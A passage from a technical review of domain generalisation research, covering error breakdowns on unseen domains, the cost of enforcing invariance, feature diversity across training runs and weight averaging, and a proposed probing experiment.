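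Comparing two networks unit by unit is unreliable because the order of the units is arbitrary. *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions* (Zhang and Bottou, 2022) uses a test that does not depend on the order. If adding one network's features to another's lowers the loss of the best linear classifier, the added features contain information that the other network's features lack. Measuring similarity between runs in this way does not involve domains, and it does not show whether the features that two runs share are reliable.

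### Where the error on a new domain comes from

Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, divide a network's error on an unseen domain into four parts. They start from four error rates, all for linear classifiers on the network's features:

1. the network's own error on the training domains;
2. the error on the new domain of the best classifier for that domain alone;
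3. the error on the new domain of the best single classifier for the training domains and the new domain together;
4. the network's own error on the new domain.

Suppose these rates are 2%, 10%, 14% and 30%. Then 2 points of the final error come from fitting the training domains imperfectly. Another 8 come from the features separating the classes less well in the new domain. A further 4 come from the features separating the classes differently there, so that no single classifier suits all the domains. The last 16 come from the classifier, since a better one exists for these features but training did not produce it.

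Only the 4-point part is a failure of invariance in the features, as Arjovsky and colleagues define it. The 16-point part could arise even if the network encodes a cow's shape well, because its classifier could still rely on the grass.

Galstyan and colleagues applied this breakdown to seven training methods, including ordinary training, invariant risk minimisation and CORAL. They tested individual models, not averaged ones, so their results describe the kind of network that goes into an average.

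The first dataset is a version of Colored MNIST in which every domain has its own random colour for each digit. With all seven methods, an image's training domain could eventually no longer be identified from its features. With six of them, a probe could still recognise an unseen domain, and the error in classifying digits from that domain was usually above 80%. The features separated the digits within each domain, so most of this error came from the misalignment between domains and the choice of classifier.

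The exception was a method that penalises statistical dependence between the features and the domain. With a suitably strong penalty, the unseen domain also became indistinguishable from the others, and the error fell to 9%, the same as in training. With a weaker penalty, the error stayed above 70% throughout training, but its main source shifted from underfitting to the other three parts, a change that accuracy alone would not have shown.

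*On the benefits of representation regularization in invariance based domain generalization* (Shui, Wang and Gagné, 2021) gives an example of a representation that is invariant across the training domains but fails on a new one. Inputs in one training domain lie between 0 and 2, and the classes change at 1. Inputs in the other lie between 3 and 5, and the classes change at 4, in the opposite order. A representation can cut the second interval at 4 and rearrange the pieces to match the first interval exactly. Each class then has the same features in both domains, and one classifier makes no errors. If a new domain is the second one shifted right by 0.2, inputs between 4 and 4.2 fall on the wrong side of the cut, and a fifth of one class is mislabeled. Invariance therefore has to be measured on the unseen domain as well as the training domains.

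Galstyan and colleagues found a different pattern on Camelyon17, the dataset of tumour images from several hospitals. The features were about as invariant to an unseen hospital as to the training hospitals, but this invariance did not correlate with the error. For the better models, the largest part of the error came from features that no longer separated tumours from healthy tissue. During ordinary training, the features became more domain-invariant after the first few passes through the data, and their ability to separate the classes in a new hospital began to vary widely.

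They also tried a network pre-trained on ImageNet without labels, whose features clearly revealed which hospital an image came from. Training only a classifier on top of these features gave an error of 7.7% on the test hospital, compared with 28.7% for a network trained from random weights. Good performance on a new domain evidently does not require domain-invariant features. The comparison does not show that invariance hurt performance, because the two networks also differed in architecture and pre-training.

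### The cost of demanding more invariance

Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, argue that requiring invariance across all training domains discards useful information. They consider features $Z$ that maximise

$$I(Z;Y)-\lambda\sum_{i<j} I\big(Z;D\mid Y,\,D\in\{i,j\}\big),$$

where $Y$ is the label and $D$ the domain. $I$ is *mutual information*, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. The sum penalises every pair of domains whose features differ within a class.

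Each new domain adds penalties that are never negative, so the best achievable value of the objective cannot rise. If the best features satisfy every constraint exactly, the information they carry about the label cannot rise either. The proof treats that information as a fixed function of the representation, but adding a domain also changes the data. It also does not separate useful information from harmful information, although losing a background cue is an improvement if data from the tenth domain show that the cue is unreliable.

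Their example has four domains and a label of $+1$ or $-1$. In two domains, feature $X_1$ equals the label and $X_2$ is noise, and in the other two the roles are reversed. They argue that a representation with the same distribution in all four domains, given the label, must suppress at least one of the features. This claim is false if the noise is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. In every domain, the average $(X_1+X_2)/2$ then equals the label half the time and is 0 otherwise, so it is invariant and uses both features.

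A classifier that guesses when the average is 0 is right 75% of the time. If the two groups of domains are equally common, no classifier that uses only $X_1$ and $X_2$ can do better. A classifier that is also given the group could be right every time. Invariance across all four domains therefore lowers accuracy, but avoiding this loss requires a way to tell which group an image belongs to.

Their method, MESSI, tries to infer such groups. It uses one network with several small "expert" parts, and a router decides how much each expert contributes to an image's features. The training penalty aligns two domains within an expert mainly when the router sends that expert images of the same class from both. Nguyen and colleagues then varied the strength of the penalty on one split of PACS and measured how well a probe could identify the domain within each class:

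| Penalty strength | Domain probe accuracy (%) | Accuracy on the unseen domain (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.4 | 89.2 |
| 0.01 | 89.5 | 91.7 |
| 0.1 | 80.1 | 89.2 |
| 1 | 75.5 | 84.1 |
| 10 | 34.6 | 16.1 |

A probe on the most accurate network's features still identified the domain of about 90% of images, compared with 33% for guessing among the three training domains. At the strongest setting, the features no longer revealed the domain, but the network could barely distinguish the classes. Low probe accuracy is therefore a good sign only if the features still predict the label.

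MESSI scored 90.9% on PACS, while networks with the same architecture scored 89.1% without any alignment and 87.1% when all pairs of domains were aligned. Without the terms that make the router's choices decisive and balanced, selective alignment scored 89.0%, no better than no alignment. Choosing which domains to align therefore avoided the loss from aligning them all, but raised accuracy only in combination with those terms.

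A second experiment used rotated and coloured digits, with 3 to 17 training domains but a fixed total number of images. As the number of domains grew, accuracy on the unseen domain first rose and then fell. With the strongest version of the CORAL penalty, which aligns all domains, it fell from a peak of 67.7% to 59.8% at 17 domains. With the weakest version it fell from 72.0% to 69.4%, and with MESSI from 75.3% to 73.5%. Having fewer images per domain could explain some of the decline, but the steeper fall under a stronger penalty fits the argument about invariance.

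MESSI's experts share most of a network and train together, so these results do not show what averaging models from separate runs would do. They still make it doubtful that an ideal average would be as domain-invariant as possible.

### Features that one run misses

Zhang and Bottou tested whether runs that differ only in their random seed learn different features. They trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, concatenated the networks' features, and fitted a linear classifier to the result for each new task. Concatenation keeps every feature of every run, whereas a weight average can hold no more features than one network.

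| Source of the features | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet (%) | iNaturalist (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 23.5 | 75.6 | 37.9 | 73.2 |
| One network, four times as wide | 375 | 78.5 | 38.7 | 74.8 |
| Four ResNet-50s, trained as one network | 94 | 75.6 | 41.9 | 74.1 |
| Four ResNet-50s, trained separately | 94 | 78.2 | 46.6 | 78.2 |
| Ten ResNet-50s, trained separately | 235 | 78.4 | 49.7 | 79.6 |

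Ten separately trained networks together made 11% fewer errors than one network on ImageNet, 19% fewer on iNaturalist's photographs of plants and animals, and 24% fewer on CIFAR-100. The widest single network had more parameters but did worse on both iNaturalist and CIFAR-100, so size does not explain the gain. When four networks were trained together as one, a single branch contributed most of the performance.

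The gain implies that each run misses features that other runs have learned, or at least does not encode them in a form that a linear classifier can use. Zhang and Bottou explain that training allows this because two networks that both reach the lowest possible loss carry equivalent information about the training labels, so neither can use the other's features to predict those labels better. In Allen-Zhu and Li's car example, a network that detects wheels may not need to detect headlights until it is tested on images that show cars from the front.

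Ordinary training may even remove such redundant features. Adding weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, raised a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.4% to 94.9%. But a linear classifier trained on the network's features to classify CIFAR-100 scored only 29.2%, compared with 49.7% without weight decay.

In tests with only one or five labelled examples per class, combining the features of five snapshots from a single run worked about as well as combining those of five separate runs, and much better than using the best snapshot alone. Zhang and Bottou conclude that a network learns features during training and later loses them. A running average of the weights might preserve some of these features, but they concatenated the snapshots' features instead of averaging their weights.

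These results support the premise of spurious feature diversification, that different training runs learn different features, but they do not show which of those features are invariant. The linear classifier learned from labelled examples of the new task, so it could select the features that were useful for it. Averaging combines the models without such examples.

Their test on Camelyon17 is closer to domain generalisation, because the labels came only from the training hospitals. Accuracy on a new hospital rose from 66.6% with one network to 76.5% with the combined features of twenty networks, and the standard deviation between repetitions fell from 9.8 to 0.5 points. This large drop suggests that much of the gain comes from cancelling differences between runs. Replacing ordinary training with a method that equalises the loss across domains gave 76.4%, so an explicit invariance penalty did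 not improve accuracy with the combined features.

### Heat maps of an averaged network

Lin and colleagues examined an averaged network more directly with Grad-CAM, which uses the gradient of a class's score to produce a heat map of the image regions that raise the score. They compared CLIP, its version fine-tuned on ImageNet, and the weight average of the two. The maps for CLIP and the fine-tuned model highlighted different features, and the averaged model's map covered more of these features than either of the other two maps, as spurious feature diversification predicts.

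However, the images are weak evidence because they show only a few cases and do not measure how often the pattern occurs or how much each region affects the prediction. A heat map shows where a network responds but not which property it responds to. Heat on a dog's body could reflect its shape or its fur, and only shape is reliable in the paper's example.

A wider map is also unsurprising, because if two models respond to different regions, the gradient of their averaged score combines both. Its map will usually be wider than either model's even if the extra regions don't improve accuracy. It would be more informative to cover or replace regions in many images and record how the prediction changes. Lin and colleagues did this with artificial colour patches, but not with photographs.

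### The missing measurement

A limited literature search found no study that compares the domain information in a weight average or prediction ensemble with that in its members. Neither the variance explanation of Arpit and colleagues nor the flatness explanation of Cha and colleagues requires such a measurement.

The experiment could use existing techniques. An experimenter could fine-tune twenty networks from the same initial weights on three PACS domains, average their weights, and freeze the twenty networks and the averaged one. They could then train probes on each network's features to predict an image's domain among images of the same class, including images from the unseen domain. They should use both linear and non-linear probes, put the features on a common scale, and test the probes on held-out images.

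A weight average has as many features as each member, so they can be compared directly. Concatenating the members' features to represent a prediction ensemble would make the ensemble look less invariant by construction, because the best linear probe on a set of features can never have a higher loss than the best one on a subset. A fairer test would apply the same probe to the ensemble's averaged class scores and to each member's scores.

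If weight averaging makes features domain-invariant, the domain probe should be clearly less accurate on the averaged model's features than on those of the individual models, while a label classifier should be at least as accurate. If averaging only removes random variation, the domain could become easier to identify because less noise would obscure it. The error breakdown of Galstyan and colleagues would also show whether the averaged model's gain on the unseen domain comes from better features or from a better classifier on top of them.

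Domain probes cannot show which cues a network uses, because a network can encode the background and still ignore it when classifying. Finding out which cues it uses requires images with several known cues, such as background, colour and lighting. For each cue, the experimenter would measure how well a probe recovers it and how much the prediction changes when the cue is edited in the image. The weight average should respond to more cues than a single member model does if the spurious feature diversification explanation is right, and to fewer if averaging keeps only what the runs share.

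The comparison should also include a single network with the same in-domain accuracy as the average. Otherwise, a difference in the features might arise only because the average is a better classifier. Repeating the experiment with several separate groups of twenty runs would show whether the difference exceeds the variation between groups.
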